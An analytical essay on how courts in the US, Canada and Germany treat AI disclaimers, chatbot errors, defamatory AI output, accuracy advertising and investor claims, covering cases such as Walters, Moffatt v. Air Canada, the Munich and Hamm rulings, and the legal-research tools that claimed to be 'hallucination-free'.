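Calvert's point about error reduction answers the worry that a developer could write one disclaimer and stop trying to reduce errors. OpenAI would have looked much less careful if it had issued its warnings without its training work. His point about transparency is less convincing because his examples are the general warnings in OpenAI's terms of use. Nothing in Cason's reasoning treats a developer more favourably for saying how often the output is wrong, so it gives developers an incentive to issue general warnings but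 not to disclose error rates, which would be more useful.

Walters and Volokh also conflict less than they seem to, because Volokh is concerned with ordinary readers who take an accusation as possibly true, while Cason ruled on a reader with unusual reasons to know it was false. Nataly Tedone, a lawyer writing on the media-law blog Inforrm a year after the decision, expects that as people come to trust AI systems and build them into their work, it will become harder to say that a reasonable user would not take the output as fact, whatever the disclaimer says. The same general warning may therefore protect a developer less as its system becomes more reliable.

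### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

A German court has already ruled on a case with ordinary readers. The claimants were a Munich publishing house and one of its subsidiaries. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the publisher's name, and the AI Overview for that search began with "yes". It described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions, and advised readers what to do about them. The system had apparently confused the claimants with other companies. None of the linked pages made the connection, and the first source did not mention the claimants.

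On 28 May 2026 the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of these claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The case (26 O 869/26) differed from Walters in two ways that matter for warnings. The claimants sought an injunction rather than damages, so they did not have to show financial loss. German law also grants this kind of injunction without proof of fault, so Google's care in building the system was irrelevant. The remaining questions were whose statement the overview was and how readers would understand it.

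The court held that the statement was Google's own, because the system had evaluated the search results and combined them into claims that none of the sources made. Google replied that users can see the links and understand that the content comes from elsewhere. At the hearing, its lawyers added that users know they can't trust AI-generated information blindly and have to check it.

The judges rejected this defence in paragraph 43 of the judgment. They accepted that users may be able to check an overview against its links, and may even know that they should. But a publisher is still liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages. If a headline makes a complete claim, the newspaper is liable for what it tells people who read only the headline, even when the article inside corrects it. The overview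 also made a complete claim, and the judges found no sign in it that the content might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to check.

They then reasoned that Google's defence conflicted with its emphasis on how useful AI Overviews are, since much of that usefulness would disappear if everyone regarded them as unreliable and had to open every link. The same reasoning applies to any developer that advertises a product as time-saving and then relies in court on users having checked everything. It is also a good answer to the argument that AI output is only a first attempt at research, since people use a summary mainly to avoid doing the research.

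Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled earlier that a search engine has to act only when someone notifies it of an obvious violation, because it can't investigate millions of other people's pages. The Munich court thought this reasoning did not fit AI Overviews, since Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it without contacting anyone. The judges did not need to decide whether Google's duty to check begins only after a complaint, because the publisher had complained by email and through Google's online form. They refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. If they had, the victim of a less obvious falsehood would have had nobody to sue, since the linked websites never made the claim.

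The ruling leaves open whether a prominent warning would have changed the outcome. The judges mentioned that the overview carried no sign of unreliability, which suggests that such a sign might matter. They described an information box that users could open from a menu beside the overview, but evidently did not think this was enough. Their reasoning does not involve a line of fine print like the one American users see.

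A general warning would probably not have protected Google. Users could only have learned from it that AI makes mistakes and that they should check its output, and the judges had already assumed that users might know this. A warning attached to the particular claim would be a stronger defence. If the overview had stated that no source connected the publisher with the dubious companies, readers would have understood it quite differently, but a system that could generate that warning could also have left out the accusation.

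A court of first instance issued the judgment in proceedings for an interim injunction. An appeal in such proceedings can go no further than the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The parties would have to fight a full lawsuit before the Federal Court of Justice could decide whether its search-engine rules cover AI Overviews.

The Hamburg regional court had taken a similar approach in September 2025. Grok, xAI's chatbot, had posted on X that Campact, a German campaign group, received taxpayers' money. Campact denied this and obtained an interim injunction. The court attributed the post to xAI, which ran the account that published it. Because the post was public, xAI could not argue, as OpenAI had, that the only reader was well informed.

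### Knowledge of a specific falsehood in Starbuck v. Google

In the United States, where public figures have to prove actual malice, Robby Starbuck is trying to provide the evidence that Walters lacked. Starbuck, a conservative activist, discovered in December 2023 that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. He complained on X, tagging Google's chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him. He complained again two months later, and in July and August 2025 he wrote to Google's legal department. His lawsuit covers 22 statements that he says Google's AI produced after those letters, including accusations of rape and an invented guilty plea over a shooting.

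PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* quotes Google's response that the claims mostly concern Bard hallucinations it addressed in 2023. That may be true of Starbuck's early complaints, but all 22 statements date from August to October 2025.

In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). At this stage, which comes much earlier than summary judgment, the judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and, in Delaware, asks only whether he could conceivably win. Google did not dispute, for this motion, that AI output can be defamatory, so the ruling doesn't settle that either.

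Google argued that no reasonable reader would rely on output that came with a warning, and that warning people is inconsistent with actual malice. Adams said that she couldn't yet assess either argument, because she had no evidence of what the warnings said, how prominent they were or which users had seen them. She distinguished Walters on the same basis, since Cason ruled in that case only after both sides had gathered evidence.

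Some differences will remain even when Google produces that evidence. The test in Delaware is whether a reader would understand a statement as defamatory, regardless of whether the actual reader believed it. Disbelief like Riehl's, which helped OpenAI in Georgia, would therefore count for less. Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately designed its AI to defame him, and Adams noted that Google had cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim of intentional falsehood.

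The ruling does show that a general warning may not end a lawsuit early. It didn't in Georgia either, where the Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* let Walters's case continue in January 2024 without giving reasons. OpenAI needed another sixteen months to win. While a case continues, the claimant's lawyers can question employees and ask for documents, which a developer may dislike more than paying damages.

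To establish actual malice, Starbuck has to show that the people responsible for the output knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Knowledge elsewhere in the company is not enough. Adams, who had not seen Starbuck's letters, found it possible that they described the same falsehoods and reached the right people at Google. The letters were written before any of the 22 statements appeared, so they could have put Google on notice only if its AI was already producing the same accusations. Starbuck will have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases normally require.

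His other evidence is output from Google's chatbot, which generated claims that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had built in a bias against people like him. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to trust a system whose falsehoods were the reason for his lawsuit. Adams let both claims stand for now because little is known about what such systems can report about themselves. When Starbuck sued, Volokh called such output a red herring on The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). That seems right, since a language model can generate false statements about itself as easily as false accusations against a person. But Volokh thought the notices were different, because continuing to publish a statement after learning that it is false might well amount to actual malice.

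If courts accept this theory, developers have more to fear from complaints than from error rates. A letter from Starbuck identifies the false statement and the person it harms, whereas an error rate shows only that some share of a developer's answers is wrong. After such a letter, a general warning that AI can make mistakes is of little use, because it does not correct the false statement. This might tempt a developer to keep such letters from anyone who could act on them, which is also risky because the US Supreme Court held in Harte-Hanks (1989) that deliberately avoiding the truth can be evidence of actual malice.

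### Wolf River Electric and the ordinary claimant

Walters and Starbuck are both public figures, so neither case shows how much a general warning helps the defendant when the plaintiff has to prove only negligence. A lawsuit by Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, might show this. The company sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that falsely described it as a defendant in a lawsuit by the state's attorney general, and Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts as a result.

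If the courts treat Wolf River as a private company, it will not need to prove actual malice to establish fault. It also claims real losses, and its customers had no inside knowledge that would have helped them recognise the error. Google would have to rely much more heavily on its warning and on evidence of its efforts to prevent errors. So far, the parties have disputed which court should hear the case. Google moved it to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed a deadline, according to Reason's *Large Libel Models*, a collection of posts about such lawsuits. That decision did not address the warning.

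## Customer-service chatbots and misrepresentation

When a company's chatbot misleads a customer, the usual claim is negligent misrepresentation, and the customer must prove, among other things, that it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot. The person who lost money is also the one who read the chatbot's answer, so the company can argue that the customer saw the warning and should have checked the answer. In a defamation case, by contrast, the injured person has usually never seen the developer's warning.

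Customers normally sue the deployer, such as the airline or clinic whose website carries the chatbot. The developer may then bear some of the loss, depending on separate rules and on its contract with the deployer.

### The five elements in Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver. Air Canada offers reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. According to the website's chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page stating that the airline does not accept requests after travel. Moffatt paid full fare in both directions, applied for the refund within a week and spent months emailing the airline. An Air Canada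 representative eventually admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link.

Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and did not name a legal theory. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the tribunal member treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements.

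Rivers found in a single sentence that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer. Such a duty would be harder to establish against a chatbot's developer, which sells nothing to the airline's passengers.

**A false or misleading statement.** Air Canada's own web page contradicted the chatbot, so the airline argued instead that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it.

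Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. He had very little evidence, because the airline told him nothing about how the chatbot worked. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, suggests on his website that the airline could have described the chatbot's training and testing, and could have argued that the chatbot's answer was wrong but not negligent.

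Air Canada's best argument against reasonable reliance was that the correct rule was one click away. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why its bereavement page was "inherently more trustworthy" than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had no reason to know which was right. This seems fair, since people usually follow a link to find out more rather than to check what they have just read.

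**Loss.** Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at full fare. Moffatt said an Air Canada agent had quoted about C$380 each way by telephone, and the airline, which knew its own fares, offered no other figure. After adding taxes and charges, Rivers calculated that the flights should have cost C$979.48 instead of C$1,630.36, and awarded the difference, C$650.88. (The two ticket prices in his decision actually add up to C$1,640.36, so the award appears to be C$10 too low.)

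### The defences Air Canada did not present

Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the standard terms on which it carries passengers. It described these terms but did not give the tribunal a copy. Rivers held that a "sophisticated litigant" should know to produce a contract it relies on, so he rejected the defence without deciding whether the terms would have protected the airline. Sookman adds that Air Canada does not seem to have relied on a website disclaimer either. Moffatt is therefore weak evidence about the effect of disclaimers.

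The Air Canada case is also weak evidence about hallucinations. A spokesperson for the airline told the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine, for its article *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, that the company had developed the chatbot before generative AI became available. Presumably someone had written the wrong answer or forgotten to update it, and a colleague could have found the mistake by reading the script. A language model might give the same wrong answer in one conversation out of a thousand. Nobody can proofread those answers in advance, so a dispute about carelessness would depend much more on how the company had tested the system.

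### The false specialist titles in Hamm

A German court has since dealt with a chatbot that did invent its answers. Aesthetify, a company in Recklinghausen, offers cosmetic treatments such as Botox. Its managing directors are two doctors known publicly as "Dr Rick and Dr Nick". On 3 April 2025 a user asked the clinic's chatbot whether the doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes and offered to book an appointment. When asked further questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and in "aesthetic treatments". Neither doctor had completed any specialist training, and the last two titles do not exist in Germany. According to the clinic, its contractor had given the chatbot only the clinic's own texts, which did not contain these claims.

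The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia sent the clinic a formal warning. The clinic switched the chatbot off and had it reprogrammed to respond neutrally to questions containing the German word for a medical specialist and to filter the word out of its answers. The clinic admitted the mistake but refused to sign a promise, backed by a penalty, not to repeat it. The association sued, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm (4 UKl 3/25) prohibited the three claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach.

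The association relied on Germany's Unfair Competition Act, which prohibits misleading commercial conduct that is likely to affect consumers' decisions. Unlike Moffatt, it did not have to prove that the clinic had been careless or that a customer had relied on the chatbot and lost money. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers were not the clinic's conduct. Härting, a German law firm, explains that the court attributed the answers to the clinic because the clinic was responsible for the chatbot and had enough influence over it. The judges took the chatbot's easy repair as proof of that influence.

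The judges added that the clinic would have lost even if the case had depended on whether it had taken reasonable care. Patients considering cosmetic treatment want to know about a doctor's qualifications, and the clinic advertised the specialist titles of other doctors it employed. It should have expected the question and could have installed the filter before launch. The judges left open whether a company is also responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question.

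The clinic's last argument was that the false titles could not have affected anyone's decision, because consumers know that chatbots make mistakes and check the answers, and the doctors' profiles on the website were correct. The court did not accept that consumers generally think or act this way. It found that many particularly trust a computer's answer, because people generally think machines make fewer mistakes than humans. The judges added that if customers distrusted AI answers, the clinic would surely not have chosen a chatbot to communicate with them.

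The court cited no survey for its finding about trust, and the survey by Kelley and colleagues seems to be evidence against it, since most respondents already knew that generative AI makes mistakes. But someone can know this and still assume that a clinic's own chatbot is right about the clinic's directors. The court's remark about the clinic's motives is more convincing, and it resembles the Munich court's objection to Google's defence of AI Overviews. Still, a company might install a chatbot to save on staff even if its customers only half trust it.

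The ruling may be overturned. According to Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026), the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice because it considered the question of who is responsible for a chatbot's false statements particularly significant. In June 2026, the law firm CMS's case summary, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), listed the judgment as not final, and *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, described the case as already on appeal. The Federal Court of Justice had apparently not ruled by late November, when *KI-Chatbots* (2026), a German news report on the risks for insurance brokers, still cited the Hamm judgment as the authority.

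### What a warning beside the chat window would change

Suppose Air Canada had displayed "This assistant can make mistakes" beside its chatbot but not on its bereavement page. Moffatt would then have had some reason to trust the page more, which answers one of Rivers's two questions. The other, why a customer should have to double-check the airline's answers about its own rules, would remain. In National Magazine, Sookman asks whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI's advice "when you know they can be unreliable", and says the answer involves many ifs. The warning would have given Air Canada a real defence, though I think it could still have failed.

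Eckert notes that the EU's AI Act requires companies, from 2 August 2026, to ensure that users know they are communicating with an AI. A deployer could use this disclosure as part of a defence that the customer should have been cautious, although it contains no information about reliability.

A company that publishes a very low error rate strengthens the case of the rare customer who gets a wrong answer, because the figure makes relying on the chatbot look more reasonable. Suppose the airline had disclosed that its chatbot got 2% of refund questions wrong (an invented figure). With C$650 at stake, relying on an unchecked answer would cost C$13 on average, so a court might expect a sensible customer to spend a minute following the link. At 0.1%, the average cost falls to 65 cents, and not checking looks quite reasonable. As in Walters, a general warning doesn't strengthen the customer's case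 in this way.

This is a fairly clear way the law could favour vagueness, but it depends on courts accepting that a general warning makes reliance unreasonable. Rivers did not have to decide that, the Hamm judges were unsympathetic to a similar argument, and some proposed bills would give such disclaimers no effect. A low error rate would also help the company show that it had taken care, which Air Canada had no evidence of. However, the company could still get that benefit if it kept its test results private and produced them only if a customer sued.

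A warning can also tell customers which answers to check. A warning such as "This assistant may be wrong about refunds after travel, so read the bereavement page before you book" gives no error rate, but it would probably have prevented Moffatt's loss. It would also have given the company a much stronger defence than a general warning, because a customer who ignored it would have had difficulty arguing that doing so was reasonable.

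Access to a human employee is a weaker substitute. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), from 1 January 2027 businesses in California must try to connect chatbot customers to a person within 15 minutes or call them back. That makes it easier to check an answer, but customers may not think to ask about an answer if they don't know it is doubtful. Moffatt spoke to an Air Canada employee on the day of the first booking. They discussed the size of the discount, but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned whether passengers could claim it after travelling.

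A company can give a specific warning only if it knows where its chatbot fails, and by then it can often fix the problem. Aesthetify's filter helped patients more than a notice about specialist titles would have. A general warning beside the chat window would probably not have protected the clinic. It would have made it harder for the judges to say that consumers don't expect errors, but their point about why the clinic had installed the chatbot would still have applied. A notice that the chatbot could not answer questions about qualifications would have been a better defence, though the chatbot's confident answers to such questions would have contradicted it.

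### How much of the loss reaches the developer

Neither Moffatt nor the German consumer association sued the company that built the chatbot. According to National Magazine, a deployer sued in Canada could add the developer as a third party to try to recover the money if it lost, and the customer might then sue the developer too. Shortly after the Moffatt ruling, Meghan Bridges, a commercial litigator, told the magazine that the main unanswered question was whether an AI company owes a duty of care to a consumer with whom it has no contract. No Canadian court had decided this at the time.

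The developer would probably blame how the deployer set up the chatbot. Kirsten Thompson, another lawyer in the article, compares this to a dispute over a bad temporary worker, in which the employer blames the staffing agency's choice and the agency blames the employer's training. The argument is a serious one for chatbots because the developer knows how often its model invents things, while the airline knows its refund rules and chooses which documents to give the model.

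Using a contractor did not excuse Aesthetify in court, because under the Unfair Competition Act a business is also responsible for breaches by those it hires. Whether the clinic could recover its costs from the contractor would depend on their contract.

Contracts between developers and deployers can divide this risk through disclaimers, liability caps and indemnities. A disclaimer, such as an "as is" clause, makes it hard for the deployer to claim that an inaccurate system breaches the contract. A liability cap limits what the deployer can recover if it proves a breach. An indemnity is a promise by either party to cover the other's losses from a particular type of claim. In 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all announced indemnities for business customers, but these covered copyright claims, not wrong answers.

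A cap on liability can matter more than who was at fault. Suppose an airline pays a developer $60,000 a year for a chatbot, which gives 1,000 passengers a wrong answer that costs the airline $650 per passenger, or $650,000 in total. If the contract caps the developer's liability at twelve months' fees, the airline can recover at most $60,000, or about 9% of its loss, even if the developer was entirely to blame. OpenAI's consumer terms use a cap of this kind. A large airline could try to negotiate a higher cap, and Thompson expects buyers to push back against suppliers as they come to understand the technology.

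Developers that run the service themselves have no deployer to absorb the loss. The Munich court held Google directly liable for AI Overviews. *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that the regional court in Aachen has since issued an interim injunction against false claims about a senior hospital doctor that appeared in AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

DLA Piper found no comparable US ruling on a company's customer-service chatbot as of June 2026. It points to a California law, AB 316, which applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Defendants can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still present evidence about causation and about how much others were at fault, so a deployer may be able to blame the developer.

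DLA Piper sees the Canadian and German decisions as a possible trend towards holding companies, in effect, strictly liable for what their chatbots say. That describes the Hamm ruling reasonably well but fits the Moffatt decision less well, because Rivers required carelessness, and an airline that had presented its test results might have won.

### Whether deployers will demand accuracy figures

If deployers pay for a chatbot's mistakes, they should want to know how often it makes them. They can also find this out more easily than consumers, since they can run their own tests and compare suppliers before signing a contract. How much they will pay for the information depends on how many mistakes lead to claims against them.

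Suppose an airline's chatbot answers 200,000 refund questions a year and gets 1% of them wrong. If one in twenty of those 2,000 wrong answers leads to a successful claim for $650, the airline pays $65,000 a year, and halving the error rate would save it $32,500. If only one in 200 leads to a claim, the saving is $3,250, which would hardly cover the cost of comparing suppliers carefully. The lower claim rate may be more realistic, because few people would pursue an airline for fifteen months over C$650.88, as Moffatt did. Lost customers and bad publicity would add to the cost, and given the coverage of his case, Air Canada might well wish it had settled.

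An injunction creates a different incentive. A court has threatened Aesthetify with a penalty of up to €250,000 for repeating any of three specific claims, so the clinic has little interest in its chatbot's overall accuracy. It needs to ensure that those claims never appear again, and a keyword filter is more useful for that than an error rate.

Developers also have a good reason not to supply the error rate a deployer most needs, because it has to be measured after the deployer has set up the system. An airline, for example, wants to know how often the chatbot will misstate the airline's refund rules when using the airline's documents, and no general benchmark measures that. The legal advice that followed the Hamm ruling is consistent with this. DLA Piper recommends testing, monitoring and auditing chatbots, and Eckert recommends choosing the tool carefully, checking samples of its output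 and passing some questions to humans. Neither specifically suggests asking the developer for an error rate.

Contracts between developers and large deployers are usually confidential, so some deployers may already receive accuracy figures that the public never sees. Their customers would not necessarily benefit. An airline that learned its chatbot was right 99.9% of the time could use the figure to choose a supplier and defend itself in court, and still have a legal reason to tell passengers only that the chatbot can make mistakes.

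## Advertising language, warranties and statements to investors

A company that sells an AI tool for checking contracts might call it "highly reliable", "more reliable than before" or "97% accurate on contract review". US courts would almost certainly dismiss "highly reliable" as puffery and treat "97% accurate" as a statement of fact. They could treat "more reliable than before" as either. The difference matters because a buyer can sue over a wrong statement of fact, sometimes even if the seller believed it.

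### How praise becomes a promise

Courts decide whether a claim is puffery by asking whether a reasonable buyer would rely on it as a fact, which usually depends on whether anyone could prove it false. Nobody can prove "highly reliable" false, because there is no agreed error rate at which a tool stops being reliable. "More reliable than before" makes a comparison but names no task, test or earlier version, so the seller can probably find some measure on which it is true.

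Context can determine whether a slogan is puffery or a factual claim. In a 2000 case between Pizza Hut and Papa John's, a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own but became a factual claim alongside advertisements comparing Papa John's sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. "More reliable than before" might also become a factual claim if the seller printed it above a chart of benchmark scores.

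Warranty law draws a similar line. The Uniform Commercial Code is a model law that US states have adopted, with variations, for sales of goods. Under section 2-313, any "affirmation of fact or promise" about the goods creates an express warranty if it becomes "part of the basis of the bargain" (New York State Senate, *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample*, 2014). The seller doesn't have to use the word "warrant" or intend to give a warranty. But a statement that is "merely the seller's opinion or commendation" doesn't create one (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, same section).

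A buyer who sues for breach of warranty doesn't have to prove that the seller was careless. Suppose a tool really is right about 97% of contracts on average, as advertised, and many customers each use it on 100 contracts. They will average about three errors each. If the errors are independent, about 8% of the customers will see six or more by chance, at least twice the advertised rate. Customers with unusually difficult contracts will do worse.

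The seller can reduce this risk by being more precise. The claim "97% accurate on contract review" sounds like a promise about the customer's own contracts, while "In our March test, the tool found the correct termination date in 485 of 500 leases" reports a past result, which stays true however the tool performs later.

| Statement | Puffery? | Express warranty? | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
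| "Highly reliable" | Almost certainly | No | Almost nothing |
| "More reliable than before" | Depends on context | Possibly | A fair test on which the old version did better |
| "97% accurate on contract review" | No | Probably | A lower rate on the customer's contracts |
| "Correct on 485 of 500 leases in our March test" | No | Probably, but mainly about the test | A misreported test |

So legal risk doesn't rise steadily with precision. It is probably highest for the bare percentage, which is also the best advertising copy. A buyer could still argue that the lease result implied similar performance elsewhere, but that case would be harder to win.

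### What a disclaimer can remove

The Code also gives buyers implied warranties, which apply even if the seller promises nothing. The main one is that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. Section 2-316 lets sellers exclude these warranties, usually by selling the product "as is" or by mentioning "merchantability" in a conspicuous disclaimer.

Express warranties are much harder to exclude than implied ones. If a court can't reasonably reconcile a specific promise with a disclaimer, the promise normally prevails. The official commentary, in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, explains that express warranties come from the terms the parties actually bargained over, so a standard disclaimer contradicts the deal. This gives sellers one of their clearest legal reasons to be vague. A seller that offers only general praise and sells "as is" may have given no warranty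 at all, while one that advertises a figure such as 97% may be bound by it despite the same disclaimer.

However, the Code limits the use of earlier statements to add to a complete written contract, so a clause declaring the contract to be the entire agreement may keep an advertised figure out. A law firm can reduce this risk by having the figure written into the contract. Courts may also treat an online AI tool as a service rather than goods, in which case ordinary contract law would apply instead of the Code. Under either body of law, the liability caps common in AI companies' terms could limit what the buyer recovers.

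### The "hallucination-free" legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States. When LexisNexis released Lexis+ AI in October 2023, it promised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, according to LawNext's *LexisNexis Rolls Out Lexis+ AI for General Availability* (2023). Thomson Reuters said it relied on trusted content to "avoid [hallucinations]" in its Westlaw tool. Both companies used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a database for relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them.

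*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested these claims with 202 legal questions. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test so that they couldn't pick the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular place or time, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers ran them between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Another grader rescored 48 answers and agreed with the original result 85% of the time.

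Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions and did not present these figures as everyday error rates. The tools have changed since, but LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, another Thomson Reuters tool.

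The study shows that "hallucination-free" is false if read broadly, but LexisNexis read it more narrowly. Its chief product officer told Legal Dive that "linked" meant a user could check the reference by hyperlink. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI attributed to him a real case that another judge had decided. The link worked, so the citation was hallucination-free on the narrow reading. Magesh and colleagues objected that a tool could then cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer and still count as hallucination-free. A court would probably ask what an ordinary lawyer would understand by the phrase, and few lawyers would be satisfied with a working link to the wrong case.

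A competitor that loses sales because of such claims can sue under the Lanham Act, the federal law on false advertising, and can run its own tests of the product. The researchers warned that customers could sue under the Act too, but the Supreme Court held in 2014 that misled buyers can't use this part of it. LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024) advertised that the company's tool was accurate more than three times as often as a rival's, Ask Practical Law AI.

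Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management at Thomson Reuters, replied that internal testing showed AI-Assisted Research to be approximately 90% accurate "based on how our customers use it". Two lawyers had graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer had settled disagreements. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compared this with Stanford's figure of 42%, but the two are not directly comparable because the 42% counts only answers that were both complete and correct. Leaving incomplete answers out of the total raises Westlaw's accuracy to about 56%. The remaining gap may come from the questions, since Dahn said the Stanford study included types that Westlaw rarely or never received.

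His post also quoted a notice on the tool's homepage warning that the tool "can occasionally produce inaccuracies". The product carried this general warning, while Thomson Reuters gave its figure in an argument with researchers. Dahn conceded that products like this could be more explicit about their specific limitations.

### How the wording changed

LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) compared archived web pages with current ones. In spring 2024, LexisNexis published "How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations". It has since retitled the page *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations* (Wellen, 2024) and now promises citations that are "verified and reliable". But LLRX found the original wording still on the Australian site, and in its reply to the study, LexisNexis offers "100% authority-backed" citations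 in one paragraph and hallucination-free ones two paragraphs later.

By August 2025, LexisNexis (2025) was telling lawyers to vet every linked citation thoroughly. Thomson Reuters has made a similar shift. Colbert (2026), in *If You Can't Verify It, You Can't Sign It*, describes the company's standard as "fiduciary-grade AI" and explains at length how lawyers can check the output, but gives no accuracy rate. "Trustworthy" and "fiduciary-grade" are much closer to puffery than "hallucination-free" was.

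This apparent retreat into vagueness is weak evidence that the law punishes honest figures. The claims the companies dropped were overstated, and the study had made them embarrassing to repeat regardless of the legal risk. It is more telling that neither company replaced them with a measured rate on these pages. Harvey, a newer legal AI company, published its hallucination rate and a benchmark in 2024, and LLRX found little sign that it had ever promised perfection. If liability made such figures too dangerous to publish, Harvey should have been more cautious than the other two companies. As a newcomer, though, it may have had more to gain from publishing them.

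Customers have borne some of the cost of relying on advertising claims. One lawyer who had filed false citations quoted LexisNexis's "hallucination-free" paragraph to explain why he had relied on the tool, but he still had to pay a $3,500 fine.

### Performance claims made to investors

Companies also describe their AI to investors. The law firm Cooley's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026) counts seven AI-related securities lawsuits in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 14 in the first three quarters of 2025. Investors who sue for securities fraud must prove more than customers who sue under a warranty. Besides an important misstatement and a resulting loss, they must show scienter, meaning that the defendant intended to deceive or was extremely reckless.

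In *Lamontagne v. Tesla*, investors alleged that Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had misled them about the company's self-driving technology between 2019 and 2023. According to Law360, they argued that a promise of "superhuman" safety was too serious to dismiss as puffery. A federal judge dismissed the case in September 2024. According to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024), she found that most of the statements were protected forecasts, too general to support a lawsuit, or not false when Musk and Tesla made them.

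In *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit reached the same result as the lower court, but relied on falsity and scienter rather than puffery. It read the safety claims as comparing drivers with and without the technology, because Tesla had said the technology needed "a fully attentive driver". Musk's claim that the cars were "capable of zero intervention drives" did not mean they never needed help, and he had admitted he still intervened. At least four of his eight predictions about timing were opinions, and the investors had not shown that he didn't believe them.

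The investors cited data on how often drivers had to intervene, but the judges held that the data did not make the safety claims false. The vagueness of Musk's claims helped him, because the same kind of data could have directly contradicted a specific statement to investors, such as that drivers intervened once every 10,000 miles.

The Ninth Circuit also thought Tesla was less likely to have intended to deceive investors because it had told them that the technology was highly complex and might take longer than planned. That warning was general, but "a fully attentive driver" was a specific limitation that changed what the safety claims meant. The decision is not binding precedent. Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026) reported in January that the judges had refused to rehear the case. By April, Tesla was asking another court to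 dismiss a similar investor lawsuit.

Tesla has had less success against its customers. A federal court has allowed car buyers to sue as a group over its "self-driving" claims under California consumer law, which doesn't generally require proof of scienter. On appeal, Tesla argues that the buyers haven't shown they were exposed to the statements (Mealey's, *Tesla Says Certified Class Did Not Prove Members Saw 'Self-Driving' Claim*, 2026).

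The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, has pursued more basic falsehoods about whether AI did the work at all. In 2024 it settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, that had claimed to use AI in ways they did not. In 2025 it found that Presto Automation had misled investors by saying that its drive-through ordering system eliminated the need for human order-takers, when people were still handling most orders. These cases give developers little reason to fear publishing an error rate they have measured honestly.

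### The safe harbour for forecasts

Congress created a safe harbour for companies' forecasts in 1995. Under it, investors can't win a private lawsuit over a forward-looking statement if the company identified it as one and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make results differ from the forecast. Investors also lose if they can't prove that the person responsible actually knew the forecast was false or misleading. The safe harbour doesn't restrict the SEC, and it excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering.

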